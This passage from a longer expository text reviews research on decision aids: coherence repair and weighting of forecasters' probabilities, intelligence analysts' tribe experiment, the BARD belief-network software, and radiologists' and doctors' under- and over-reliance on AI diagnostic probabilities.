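Heckerman and Nathwani concluded that the network was at least as accurate as the expert. They argued that its loss of 16 micromorts did not differ significantly from the zero they assigned to him, and that it could never have outscored him under the study's design. But his loss was zero only because his judgement was the standard, and the lack of a significant difference in 53 cases does not prove that the two were equally accurate. The result supports the more modest claim that the program could closely reproduce a leading specialist's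 conclusions from a list of findings. That would still be valuable to a general pathologist with no specialist to ask.

Heckerman and Nathwani rejected the Leeds team's method of comparing the program's diagnosis with the disease the patient turned out to have, because of the way pathologists look at slides. A specialist tends to recognise the disease at once and then report mostly the features that confirm it, so any version of the program does well with a specialist's list. Non-specialists miss or misread features, and no method of combining evidence can fully make up for a wrong list. In a separate study that did use the true disease as the standard, such errors by a non-specialist completely hid the difference between the two versions.

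The team treated this as a reason to choose a different standard, but it also bears on how much the program is likely to help. A general pathologist needs the right diagnosis, and if errors in identifying features are large enough to hide the network's advantage, most patients may gain little from better calculation until those errors are reduced. The estimated saving of $6,000 a case assumes that Nathwani's diagnosis from the list of features was correct, even when the list itself contained errors.

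### Intellipath

The commercial version, Intellipath, combined the diagnostic program with reference texts and a videodisc of images, so a pathologist who was unsure whether a feature was present could look at typical and atypical examples. The American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling it in 1988. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it, some of them for training, and the team had built similar systems for other tissues, including breast, skin and bone. The images may have been as useful to pathologists as the probabilities, since in the Leeds trials a paper form that improved the collection of information had helped about as much as the computer.

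Sales show that pathologists found the product attractive, but not that it improved their diagnoses. Heckerman and colleagues planned clinical trials, funded by the US National Cancer Institute, to compare pathologists who had the network version with those who did not. The trials were to measure improvements in recognising features separately from improvements in combining them, and to test whether pathologists can tell when they need help.

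## Repairing the probability judgements of intelligence analysts

Pathfinder's evaluators judged it against the expert's own opinion, but researchers have tested a simpler aid on questions with known answers. People make their own judgements, and a computer then changes the numbers just enough to make them coherent. These tests help show whether answers produced by the rules are more accurate as well as more coherent. Several of the tests concern intelligence analysts, who often have to estimate probabilities without counts of past cases.

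### The nearest coherent answer

Suppose an analyst gives a probability of 0.7 to a coup this year and later gives 0.5 to there being no coup. The two numbers add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The repair replaces them with the nearest coherent pair, the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. It subtracts 0.1 from each, which leaves 0.6 and 0.4. Osherson, Lane and colleagues, in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, tried this on college students' estimates of the chances of various kinds of weather. None of the students gave coherent estimates, but each student's estimates were close to a coherent set.

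The Brier score shows what the analyst gains. Here the squared errors for the two statements are added together:

| | Original: 0.7 and 0.5 | Repaired: 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| There is a coup | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| There is no coup | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The repaired pair scores better by 0.02 whether or not there is a coup, even though the computer adds no information about coups. On a graph with the probability of a coup on one axis and of no coup on the other, the two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every coherent pair lies on the straight line between them. The analyst's pair lies off this line, and the repair moves it to the nearest point on the line, which is closer to both ends. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared error falls by the square of the distance moved, which is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

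De Finetti, who helped to develop the betting argument for coherence, also proved this result for the Brier score. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) describes the two as separate senses of coherence in his work, one about avoiding sure losses and the other about avoiding forecasts that a rival is certain to beat. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the second result to every continuous "proper" scoring rule. A rule is proper if people expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Someone who believes that an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 by saying so, and 0.2425 by claiming 0.65. The theorem has two parts:

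- If a set of probabilities is incoherent, some coherent set scores better however events turn out.
- If a set of probabilities is coherent, no other set scores at least as well however events turn out.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) later found exactly how far the continuity requirement can be relaxed.

The gain can be larger than the guaranteed minimum. Predd and colleagues consider forecasts of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another that must occur if the first does, as a coup this year must if there is a coup in March. The nearest coherent forecast is 0.75 for both. It reduces the squared error by 0.08 if both events happen or neither does, and by 0.48 if there is a coup this year but not in March.

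But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. An analyst who gives 0.95 to a coup and 0.07 to no coup ends up with 0.94 and 0.06. If there is no coup, the squared error falls from 1.7674 to 1.7672, and the forecast is still badly wrong. If the analyst had said 0.95 and 0.05, the repair would have changed nothing. The method also needs at least two logically related judgements, so it cannot improve a judgement on its own.

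The theorem also covers only the total score. In the first example, the repair lowers the probability of a coup from 0.7 to 0.6. If the coup happens, the new estimate is less accurate than the old one, and only the improvement in the other estimate makes up for it. A minister who asked only about the coup would have been better off with the original estimate.

### Pooling the answers of many judges

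The same method can combine the judgements of a group by finding the coherent set of probabilities closest to everyone's answers. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives a statistical reason for this. If each stated probability is a coherent value plus random noise of a certain standard kind, the nearest coherent set is the one that makes the stated numbers most probable. The reasoning is weaker when people share a bias, since a shared bias is not random noise.

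*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) distinguishes three procedures: repairing each person's answers and then pooling them, pooling first and then repairing, and doing both in one step. In simple cases the order makes no difference. Suppose a second analyst gives 0.4 to a coup and 0.4 to no coup. Repairing both analysts' answers and then averaging them gives 0.55 and 0.45. Averaging the original answers gives the same result, because one analyst's total exceeded 1 by as much as the other's fell short of it.

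An average counts everyone equally, but some judges know more than others. Organisations usually identify the better judges from past results or from an extra test, and both take time. Coherence can serve as a quick substitute. The further someone's answers have to move in the repair, the less weight they receive. One common formula is:

weight = e^(-β × distance moved)

Here β sets how severely the formula penalises incoherence. If β is 0, everyone counts equally.

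In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang and colleagues tested weighting on nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people for events connected with the 2008 US presidential election. Different people had judged different events, many of them logically complex, such as a candidate winning both Ohio and Florida. Someone who gives the candidate a 60% chance of winning Ohio cannot coherently give a 70% chance of winning both states. Wang and colleagues repaired the estimates using two ways of weighting the judges, and also using equal weights. Both weighted repairs produced significantly more accurate forecasts than the equal-weight repair, so the improvement came from the weights.

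A companion paper, *Improving Aggregated Forecasts of Probability* (2011), used the same data and found that correcting for psychological biases during the repair also helped. Simple pooling can do well without either refinement. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* reports a survey of more than 19,000 people, who gave higher probabilities to the candidates they supported. Their biases largely cancelled out, and their pooled forecasts of the state results were more accurate than those of the prediction market Intrade and the polling website FiveThirtyEight.

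### Who set foot on the moon first?

Karvetski and colleagues studied weighting in more detail in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). They asked 58 psychology students to judge the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For the moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two men was. In one experiment, 28 students judged the four statements on each topic one after another. In the other, 30 students judged one statement on every topic before judging a second statement on any of them.

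Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the answers in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*. They repaired everyone's probabilities first, so that any further gain would come from the weights. In the best case, weighting reduced the average error by 21.4% compared with an unweighted average. The gains were larger when the related statements were far apart, although that made it harder for students to be consistent.

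An example suggests why. A student who knows that Armstrong was first will say 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for either man, however many questions come in between. A student who is guessing might say 60% for Armstrong, 60% for Aldrin an hour later, and 70% for either. The repair changes the guesses to about 43%, 43% and 87%. With β at 10, the guesser gets less than 6% of the weight of the student who knows. When the questions are asked together, the guesser can make the answers add up, so coherence is a poorer sign of knowledge.

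The method also reduces the influence of people who say 50% when they mean that they have no idea. If someone gives 50% to Armstrong being first to walk on the moon, 50% to Aldrin and 50% to either man, the answers are incoherent, since the third should be the sum of the first two. But 50% for Armstrong and 50% for "not Armstrong" are coherent, so a designer has to choose the related questions carefully. Whatever the questions, the method can't detect the error of a student who is certain that Aldrin was first, because this student's answers are as coherent as the expert's and receive the same weight.

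Weighting by a student's coherence on *other* topics helped only slightly, and hardly at all when related questions were presented together. The method mostly identified who knew the answer to a particular question and did little to identify good judges in general. Collins and colleagues, however, cite evidence that the most accurate 2% of forecasters in a large geopolitical tournament were also more coherent than other forecasters on separate tasks. The study that reported this, *How generalizable is good judgment*, also describes gains of more than 30% over a simple average from weighting by coherence. The 21.4% figure better isolates the effect of the weights, because a comparison with unrepaired answers can also include gains from the repair.

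### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Intelligence agencies have mostly tried to improve judgement by training analysts in "structured analytic techniques". A 2004 US law required such techniques after the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons. Richards Heuer developed one of the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. An analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, from -2 to 2. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and treats the one with the least evidence against it as the most likely.

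This rule discards a lot of information. If a hypothesis has ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and -2, its score is -2. A rival with ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and -1 scores -1 and wins, though almost nothing supports it. The technique also has no step for base rates. A US government handbook nevertheless called it highly effective, without citing any evidence.

In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported an experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged about 14 months of experience. Half, chosen at random, learned the technique and used it on a test problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and had the training afterwards.

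The problem concerned a prisoner from an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts read how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe, such as speaking a certain language or wearing traditional clothes, and which of these characteristics the prisoner had. They gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. Two of the tribes were friendly and two hostile, and the analysts also gave the probabilities that he was friendly and that he was hostile. The simple Bayes model gives 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes, and the researchers used these as the correct answers. The analysts were not told whether the model's independence assumption held, but the researchers found no sign that any of them had thought the characteristics were related.

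The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 154% for analysts without the technique and 177% for those with it. Their probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" added up to almost exactly 100%. Psychologists have often found that people's probabilities for two opposites add up correctly, but that their totals are too high when they judge several possibilities separately.

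The researchers measured each analyst's error as the average absolute difference between the analyst's four probabilities and the correct ones. The average error was 0.26 for analysts who used the technique and 0.21 for the others. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), but it is no evidence that the technique helps. The technique also did not help analysts put the tribes in the right order.

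Analysts who used the technique were much better at rating how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 for the other analysts. But this did not improve their final probabilities. Like Phillips's student editors, they lost much of the evidence's value when combining it, and in this case the official method of combining it was also faulty.

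### How much the repair added

Repairing the probabilities reduced the average error for all 50 analysts from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. The theorem did not guarantee this, because it does not apply to absolute errors. For example, if the correct probabilities are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and an analyst gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the repair subtracts 0.1 from each number and raises the average absolute error from 0.1 to 0.15. If the researchers had used squared errors, the repair would have been certain to help, and the experiment could only have shown by how much.

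Mandel and colleagues also ran the repair on random numbers, which is a useful check on what the repair can do. The table adds two simple strategies, whose errors can be calculated from the correct probabilities above.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.33 |
| Analysts, unrepaired | 0.23 |
| Random numbers, repaired | 0.21 |
| Analysts, repaired | 0.15 |
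| 25% for every tribe | 0.135 |
| Analysts, each answer divided by the person's total | 0.13 |
| The base rates in the question | 0.095 |
| All 50 analysts, repaired and averaged | 0.09 |

The repair reduced the error of random numbers by about 36%, slightly more than it did for the analysts. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the four exclusive possibilities add up to 100%, which the repair would do for anyone's answers. After the repair, the typical analyst was still slightly less accurate than someone who gave every tribe 25%. Simply dividing each answer by the total did a little better than the nearest-set repair, although one problem with one set of correct answers can't show which method is better in general.

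Averaging the repaired answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 0.09, which was 61% lower than that of the original answers. Groups of three achieved much of this reduction. Averaging reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, since the average of many random answers approaches 25% for each tribe. But it did not improve the ranking of the tribes produced by random numbers, while the analysts' ranking kept improving as the group grew. The analysts therefore had some knowledge of the right order, which their individual errors had hidden. The pooled answer was still only slightly more accurate than copying the base rates from the question.

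Giving more weight to coherent analysts worked slightly worse than an equal average. The result differed from that for the general-knowledge questions probably because a student who knows who first walked on the moon has information that others lack, while all the analysts had read the same page.

The analysts were young, they came from one organisation, and they solved only one problem. Real questions seldom come with exact percentages or a complete list of possible answers. When they do, a program can apply Bayes's theorem to the figures directly, so nobody needs to repair an analyst's guess. The repair is more useful when people have to judge the probabilities themselves, but the gain then depends on how incoherent their judgements are.

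Although one technique failed, other training has improved forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) tested a course in avoiding common biases during four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Unlike the tribes problem, the tournaments concerned real events. The course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group.

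### Recalibration

Repair does not help an analyst whose probabilities are coherent but too cautious. Suppose that events the analyst rates at 70% happen about 84% of the time. The probabilities of 0.7 for an event and 0.3 for its denial already add up to 1, so repair leaves them unchanged. Correcting them requires recalibration, which means comparing past forecasts with what happened and adjusting new ones accordingly. Some researchers also use the word for coherent repair. One simple method of recalibration is to square the odds, which changes 0.7 to about 0.84 and 0.3 to about 0.16.

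Mandel and Barnes examined more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts and found that they were underconfident in this way. Making the forecasts more extreme removed much of the bias. This is stronger evidence of practical value than the tribes experiment, because the forecasts came from the analysts' ordinary work. But most people in the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed were overconfident, and squaring their odds would make their judgements worse. An agency therefore needs a record of how accurate its own analysts have been before it can choose a correction. It may also have to adjust the corrected probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, squaring the odds for three possibilities with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives probabilities that add up to only about 0.62.

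An average of several analysts' forecasts can be too moderate, which is a separate reason to make it more extreme. Suppose that a coup starts out as likely as not, and that two analysts have independent reports, each four times as probable if a coup is coming as if one is not. Each analyst correctly says 80%, so the average is 80%. Someone who had both reports would multiply the ratios, get odds of 16 to 1, and say 94%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) cites a proof that a weighted average of different, well-calibrated forecasts is never well calibrated, and proposes a transformation to correct the average. The right amount of correction depends on how much information the analysts share. If both had read the same report, 80% would already be correct.

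Stastny and Lehner reported in 2018 that analysts' forecasts in a classified prediction market were substantially more accurate than forecasts produced by conventional analysis on the same questions. The market combined people's estimates and showed them the combined estimate. Mandel, who favours pooling, later urged caution about how much of the advantage came from the wisdom of the crowd.

### Software for building belief networks

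Repair changes an analyst's final numbers but not the reasoning behind them. A more ambitious approach is to have analysts write down their reasoning and let a computer calculate the result. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, paid four academic teams to develop tools for structured reasoning under its CREATE programme. One team produced BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi), which analysts use to build belief networks like the one in Pathfinder. They do not need an engineer or previous knowledge of the method, because the software includes online training and step-by-step guidance.

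Delphi is a way of organising a group discussion. The members are anonymous, so that the most senior or stubborn person does not dominate, and they revise their answers after seeing what others have said. A facilitator keeps the work moving and collects the results. In BARD the members can discuss the variables, the arrows and the probabilities while building their networks. The software also turns parts of the finished network into text for the report.

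*Individuals vs. BARD* (2020) defends the approach with the same comparison to a calculator that Henrion and colleagues made three decades earlier. A network should keep people from neglecting base rates or confusing two conditional probabilities, but it cannot by itself correct an overconfident estimate that someone enters.

The team's test problems focused on patterns of evidence that people find hard. In one pattern, two causes compete to explain one observation, as in the example of appendicitis and a ruptured pregnancy. In another, the evidence comes from related sources. In the earlier factory example, a second warning from an independent test would raise the probability of a fault from 50% to 90%, but a second warning from a test that always repeats the first one's mistakes would leave it at 50%.

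The researchers ran three experiments and reported the effects as Glass's Δ, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the control group's standard deviation.

| What the experiment tested | Effect (Glass's Δ) |
|---|---|
| Individuals building networks, without group discussion | 0.8 |
| Minimal Delphi discussion, judged by the structure of people's networks | 0.5 to 1.3 |
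| The complete system, used by teams | 1.4 to 2.2 |

The third experiment randomly assigned 256 paid participants to work alone or in one of 25 teams of six to nine people using BARD. The 58 who worked alone represented "business as usual" for an intelligence analyst. They had Google's office software and could use pen-and-paper techniques. Everyone worked on three problems over five weeks, and the BARD teams did much better on each.

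The control group lacked the software, the training and the colleagues, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Working in a team could account for a good deal of the improvement. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight people working alone will on average score about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. A team of eight that recognised and adopted its best member's answer would match the smallest of the three effects without using a belief network. Groups don't always recognise their best answer, and the first experiment shows that building networks helped individuals too. But a trial that let control teams discuss the problems in the same way without building networks would be a fairer test of the software.

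The experiment also provides little evidence about real intelligence questions. The researchers wrote the problems and included the exact probabilities needed, so that each problem would have an undisputed answer. Participants had to recognise how the evidence fitted together, enter the figures and let the program calculate. An analyst assessing a foreign government's intentions also has to estimate the probabilities, and the Leeds surgeons showed how much accuracy a program can lose when experts do that. BARD has tools for collecting uncertain estimates from several people and combining them, but the experiment did not test these.

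IARPA had planned a larger, independent test of all four CREATE systems. The volunteers were paid little or nothing, and users of every system dropped out in such numbers that the agency ended the test without useful results. The BARD team had expected this and ran its own study with paid participants. Nyberg, Nicholson and colleagues report in *BARD* that some team members then moved on to a three-year project on how a program can explain a belief network's conclusions to the people who have to rely on them.

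## Radiologists who were given a machine's probabilities

A sound probability is useful only if the person who receives it uses it well. Doctors often ignored the early diagnostic programs, so their trials gave little evidence of how doctors combine a program's probability with their own. Radiology offers more opportunities to study this. According to Knowable Magazine, US regulators had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology.

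In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared radiologists' use of such a program with Bayes's theorem in an experiment. They found that the program was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average.

### X-rays with and without the program

The 227 radiologists mostly worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They assessed chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they gave a probability on a slider and could recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, a cloudy area in the lungs (airspace opacity) and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

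Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the program's probabilities added, with the patient's history added, and with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can help because a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. The program, CheXpert, had learned from 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image.

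Most of the radiologists (159) assessed each patient once. Another 33, in Vietnam, assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the program and then again with it. In these last two groups, the researchers could compare a radiologist's judgements of the same patient with and without the program.

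Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers used the opinions of five experienced chest specialists as their standard. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%, so accuracy here means agreement with the specialists. Unlike Pathfinder's expert, these specialists had not supplied the program's knowledge.

The table shows how the program and the history each changed the results. The error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the standard, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent.

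| | X-ray alone | Change with the program | Change with the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.226 | +0.003 | -0.009 |
| Average distance from the program's probability | 0.212 | -0.040 | -0.001 |
| Time per patient (seconds) | 154 | +6 | +8 |

The history reduced the error by about 4%. The program's effect on the error could have been due to chance, although the radiologists clearly moved their estimates towards its probabilities. They also took slightly longer when they used the program.

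By the specialists' standard, the program was better than 78% of the radiologists at telling patients with a finding from those without. When the researchers instead used the average opinion of the other participants as the standard, the program beat fewer than half of the radiologists. That standard may favour the participants, since they may share the same mistakes. But seeing the program's probabilities did not noticeably improve the radiologists' average accuracy under any standard the researchers tried.

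Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, analysed the same data for all 15 findings with program predictions and counted how often a radiologist's probability was on the correct side of 50%. Accuracy was 90.09% without the program and 90.61% with it. Both figures are high partly because most of the findings are rare, so a radiologist who says a finding is absent will usually be right.

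The average effect was small because larger effects in opposite directions offset each other. Radiologists became more accurate when the program was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when it gave a middling probability. Someone who followed Bayes's theorem with correct beliefs would not become less accurate on average in either case, because they could ignore any extra information that was worthless.

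### Measuring the departure from Bayes's theorem

Agarwal and colleagues adapted Grether's formula, in which both weights are 1 for someone who follows Bayes's theorem:

odds after seeing the program = (likelihood ratio of the program's figure)^a × (radiologist's own odds)^b

The radiologist's own odds come from the reading without the program. Researchers can set the likelihood ratio in a poker-chip experiment by choosing the colours of the chips, but they cannot control what a radiologist and a program will detect in an X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated from the data how likely each finding was, given both the program's figure and the radiologist's unaided judgement.

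The researchers then compared different assumptions about how the radiologists used the program's probability. One was that the radiologists allowed for the program having seen the same X-ray. Another was that they treated its probability as independent evidence. The second assumption fitted their answers much better, with a weight of 0.26 on the program and 0.88 on their own judgement.

The radiologists therefore made two errors. They gave the program too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. With a weight of 0.26, a figure from the program that should multiply the odds by 10 multiplies them by only 1.8. The radiologists also ignored the overlap between the program's evidence and their own.

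Giving the program too little weight cannot explain why it sometimes made radiologists less accurate. A radiologist who should move from 20% to 60% but stops at 40% has still improved the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if people give their own evidence full weight and make no other error, underweighting the program never leads to a worse decision than working without it. Ignoring the overlap between the program's evidence and their own can lead to a worse decision, because it may move an estimate in the wrong direction.

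These estimates assume that radiologists' unaided probabilities capture everything in their readings that overlaps with the program's. The researchers also had not preregistered this part of the analysis. In an experiment reported in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people likewise gave AI advice too little weight.

### Using the same X-ray twice

This invented example shows how ignoring the overlap can mislead a radiologist. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have an airspace opacity.

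| | Opacity | No opacity | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 | |
| The radiologist finds the X-ray suspicious | 160 | 80 | 80% / 10% = 8 |
| The program gives a probability of 43% | 60 | 80 | 30% / 10% = 3 |
| Both | 40 | 40 | 20% / 5% = 4 |

The program is well calibrated here, since 60 of the 140 patients it rates at 43% have an opacity. The prior odds are 1 to 4. A suspicious X-ray multiplies them by 8, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the radiologist treats the program's 43% as separate evidence and also multiplies by 3, the odds become 6 to 1, or 86%.

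The correct answer is 50%, because 40 of the 80 patients with both pieces of evidence have an opacity. The program's figure should have lowered the radiologist's estimate. A probability of 43% is higher than the 20% rate of opacities among all patients, but lower than the 67% rate among patients with suspicious X-rays. Among those patients, the program gives 43% to a quarter of those with an opacity and half of those without, so the correct likelihood ratio is 0.5.

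A radiologist with the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated would end with odds of 2^0.88 × 3^0.26, or about 2.4 to 1. This is a probability of 71%, up from 67%. Giving the program too little weight limits the error, but the estimate still moves in the wrong direction.

Agarwal and colleagues checked whether this happened in the experiment. In 22.5% of the assessments, the correct likelihood ratio and the one that ignores the overlap pointed in opposite directions, and seeing the program's figure increased the average error by 0.042. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would move an estimate in the right direction without overshooting, and seeing the figure reduced the average error by 0.095. In the rest, where radiologists who ignored the overlap could overshoot, the average error rose by 0.032.

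In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) tested the same error more directly with 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors read about imaginary patients who might have a urinary tract infection, then saw the results of a urine dipstick and an AI tool. Some learned that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick result into account, and a reminder appeared on every screen. Others learned that the two were independent.

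For some of the doctors, a positive AI result had a likelihood ratio of 3 and a positive dipstick had a ratio of 2. Starting from even odds, two independent positive results would give odds of 6 to 1, or 86%. If the AI tool had already made full use of the dipstick, the odds should be 3 to 1, or 75%. By Bayes's theorem, the doctors who knew of the overlap should have changed their estimates by 7.3 percentage points less on average than the others, but both groups changed them by almost the same amount.

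### Giving each case to the program or the radiologist

If radiologists are bad at combining a program's probabilities with their own judgement, a hospital may do better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best policy for diagnosing airspace opacity. The policy would use the program's probability to assign each case to the program alone, to a radiologist who could not see that probability, or to one who could. It minimises the cost of wrong decisions plus $10 for each case that a radiologist reads.

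The program did better alone than radiologists did with its help when it was confident that an opacity was absent, and radiologists did better without it when it was uncertain. Under the best policy, radiologists therefore seldom saw the program's probability. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the program decides almost every case under that policy. If the cost is high enough, radiologists read 51% of cases, mostly without the program. The policy that made the fewest costly errors also saved $4.90 a case in radiologists' time, compared with having radiologists read every case unaided.

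The best policy would be quite different if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. It would still leave some clear cases to the program to save time, but it would show radiologists the program's probability in many of the others.

The policy assumes that radiologists would read their share of cases as they did in the experiment, but they may read differently if they know that the program has removed the easy cases. The policy also covers only one finding at a time. A hospital saves no reading time by letting the program decide about an opacity if a radiologist still has to check the same X-ray for a broken rib. The best policy for one program may also be wrong for another. Agarwal and colleagues' study, first released in 2023, used a program from 2019. A more accurate program should decide more cases alone, and one that could also read the patient's history would remove some of the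 radiologists' advantage.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol have since called for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

Studies of other tasks also give reason to doubt that a person and a program will do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. This is a demanding comparison, since a doctor who improves with a program's help may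 still do worse than the program alone. The experiments date from before 2024, so they are weak evidence about the newest systems.

### Distrust and over-reliance

People may give a result too little weight simply because it came from a program. In another part of their experiment, Huang and colleagues showed each doctor either a dipstick result or an AI result and stated the same accuracy for both. The doctors changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. About a third of the doctors who saw AI results largely ignored them, compared with 7% of those who saw dipstick results.

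Some of this caution may have been justified, because the AI tool drew on the patient's medical history and the doctors had already seen parts of it before giving their first estimates. But doctors who ignored the tool tended to mention general scepticism or its lack of transparency, which suggests that distrust was the more important reason. None mentioned legal liability.

Even the doctors who used the AI tool mistakenly treated its positive and negative results as equally informative. With the stated accuracy, a negative result should change the odds by a factor of 3 and a positive result by only a factor of 2. Doctors handled this difference well for the dipstick, whose negative results they had learned to use for ruling out an infection. They were 38% less likely to cancel a planned antibiotic after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

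Radiologists' distrust of a program can fade as they use it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospitals introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Patients' death rates did not change. Radiologists may have agreed with the program more often because they had learned when it was right, or because they had stopped checking it as carefully.

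Experiments that include wrong advice on purpose show the danger of careless checking most clearly. In an older study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, described by MD Newsline, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the program was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a newer study with 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the program missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. When the program gave a false all-clear, the share of cancers radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also spent less time looking at the cancers.

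These results are consistent with the finding that radiologists give programs too little weight, because following wrong advice does not in itself show too much trust. Suppose a program is right in 90 of 100 cases and a radiologist alone in 80. If the radiologist can't tell which advice is wrong, the best strategy is to follow all of it, including the 10 mistakes. To show that people rely on a program too much, a study also has to count what they gain when it is right. The advice was wrong in almost half of the mammogram test's cases, so the test shows how harmful a mistake can be but not whether the program would help in ordinary use.

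People can also give a program's predictions too little weight on average and still let them distract from other evidence. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on radiologists reading chest X-rays, found that without AI, the patient's history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. The pattern reversed when radiologists also saw AI predictions.

### Advice from language models

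A language model gives reasons with its answer, which may convince a doctor even when the answer is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 physicians who assess skin conditions. The model's answers cited passages from medical sources, and the researchers did not tell the physicians that some of the answers and citations were wrong. Over 736 pairs of decisions, the model improved the physicians' accuracy, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

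Readers' experience seems to affect both how much a model helps them and how easily it misleads them. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which 10 readers assessed 100 chest scans with a model's help. Readers tended to decide correctly when the model was highly confident, and the researchers suggested that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong reasons. In Schramm and colleagues' study of 40 brain scans, also reported by AuntMinnie, novices benefited from a model's suggestions, while experts hardly did.

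These studies mainly counted right and wrong diagnoses, which shows whether the model helped. Working out how much weight a doctor gave the model's advice, or whether the doctor counted the same symptom twice, would require the doctor's probabilities from before and after the advice.

### Explanations, training and likelihood ratios

One possible remedy is to show radiologists why a program reached its conclusion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong advice about a third of the time. When they also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the program, they followed wrong advice about half as often. A heatmap may also help with the overlap, since it can show radiologists that the program reacted to the same shadow they did.

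In a study described by Digital Health Insights, doctors' accuracy improved by 25.8% when they saw only a model's prediction and by 17.7% when they also saw a written explanation. That difference could be due to chance. The explanations did not improve accuracy further, but they did make doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

Instructions alone have not been enough to prevent these errors. Agarwal and colleagues described the program's accuracy to the radiologists, showed them 50 example cases with its output, and made them pass a comprehension test. The radiologists still made both errors, and paying some of them for accuracy had no clear effect. The Danish doctors counted the dipstick result twice despite a reminder on every screen. They did use the dipstick well on its own, which suggests that longer training and experience can work, at least for a simple test.

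Training people to judge their own reliability might also help. Martin found that among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the program. But he did not test whether improving a radiologist's calibration would increase the gain.

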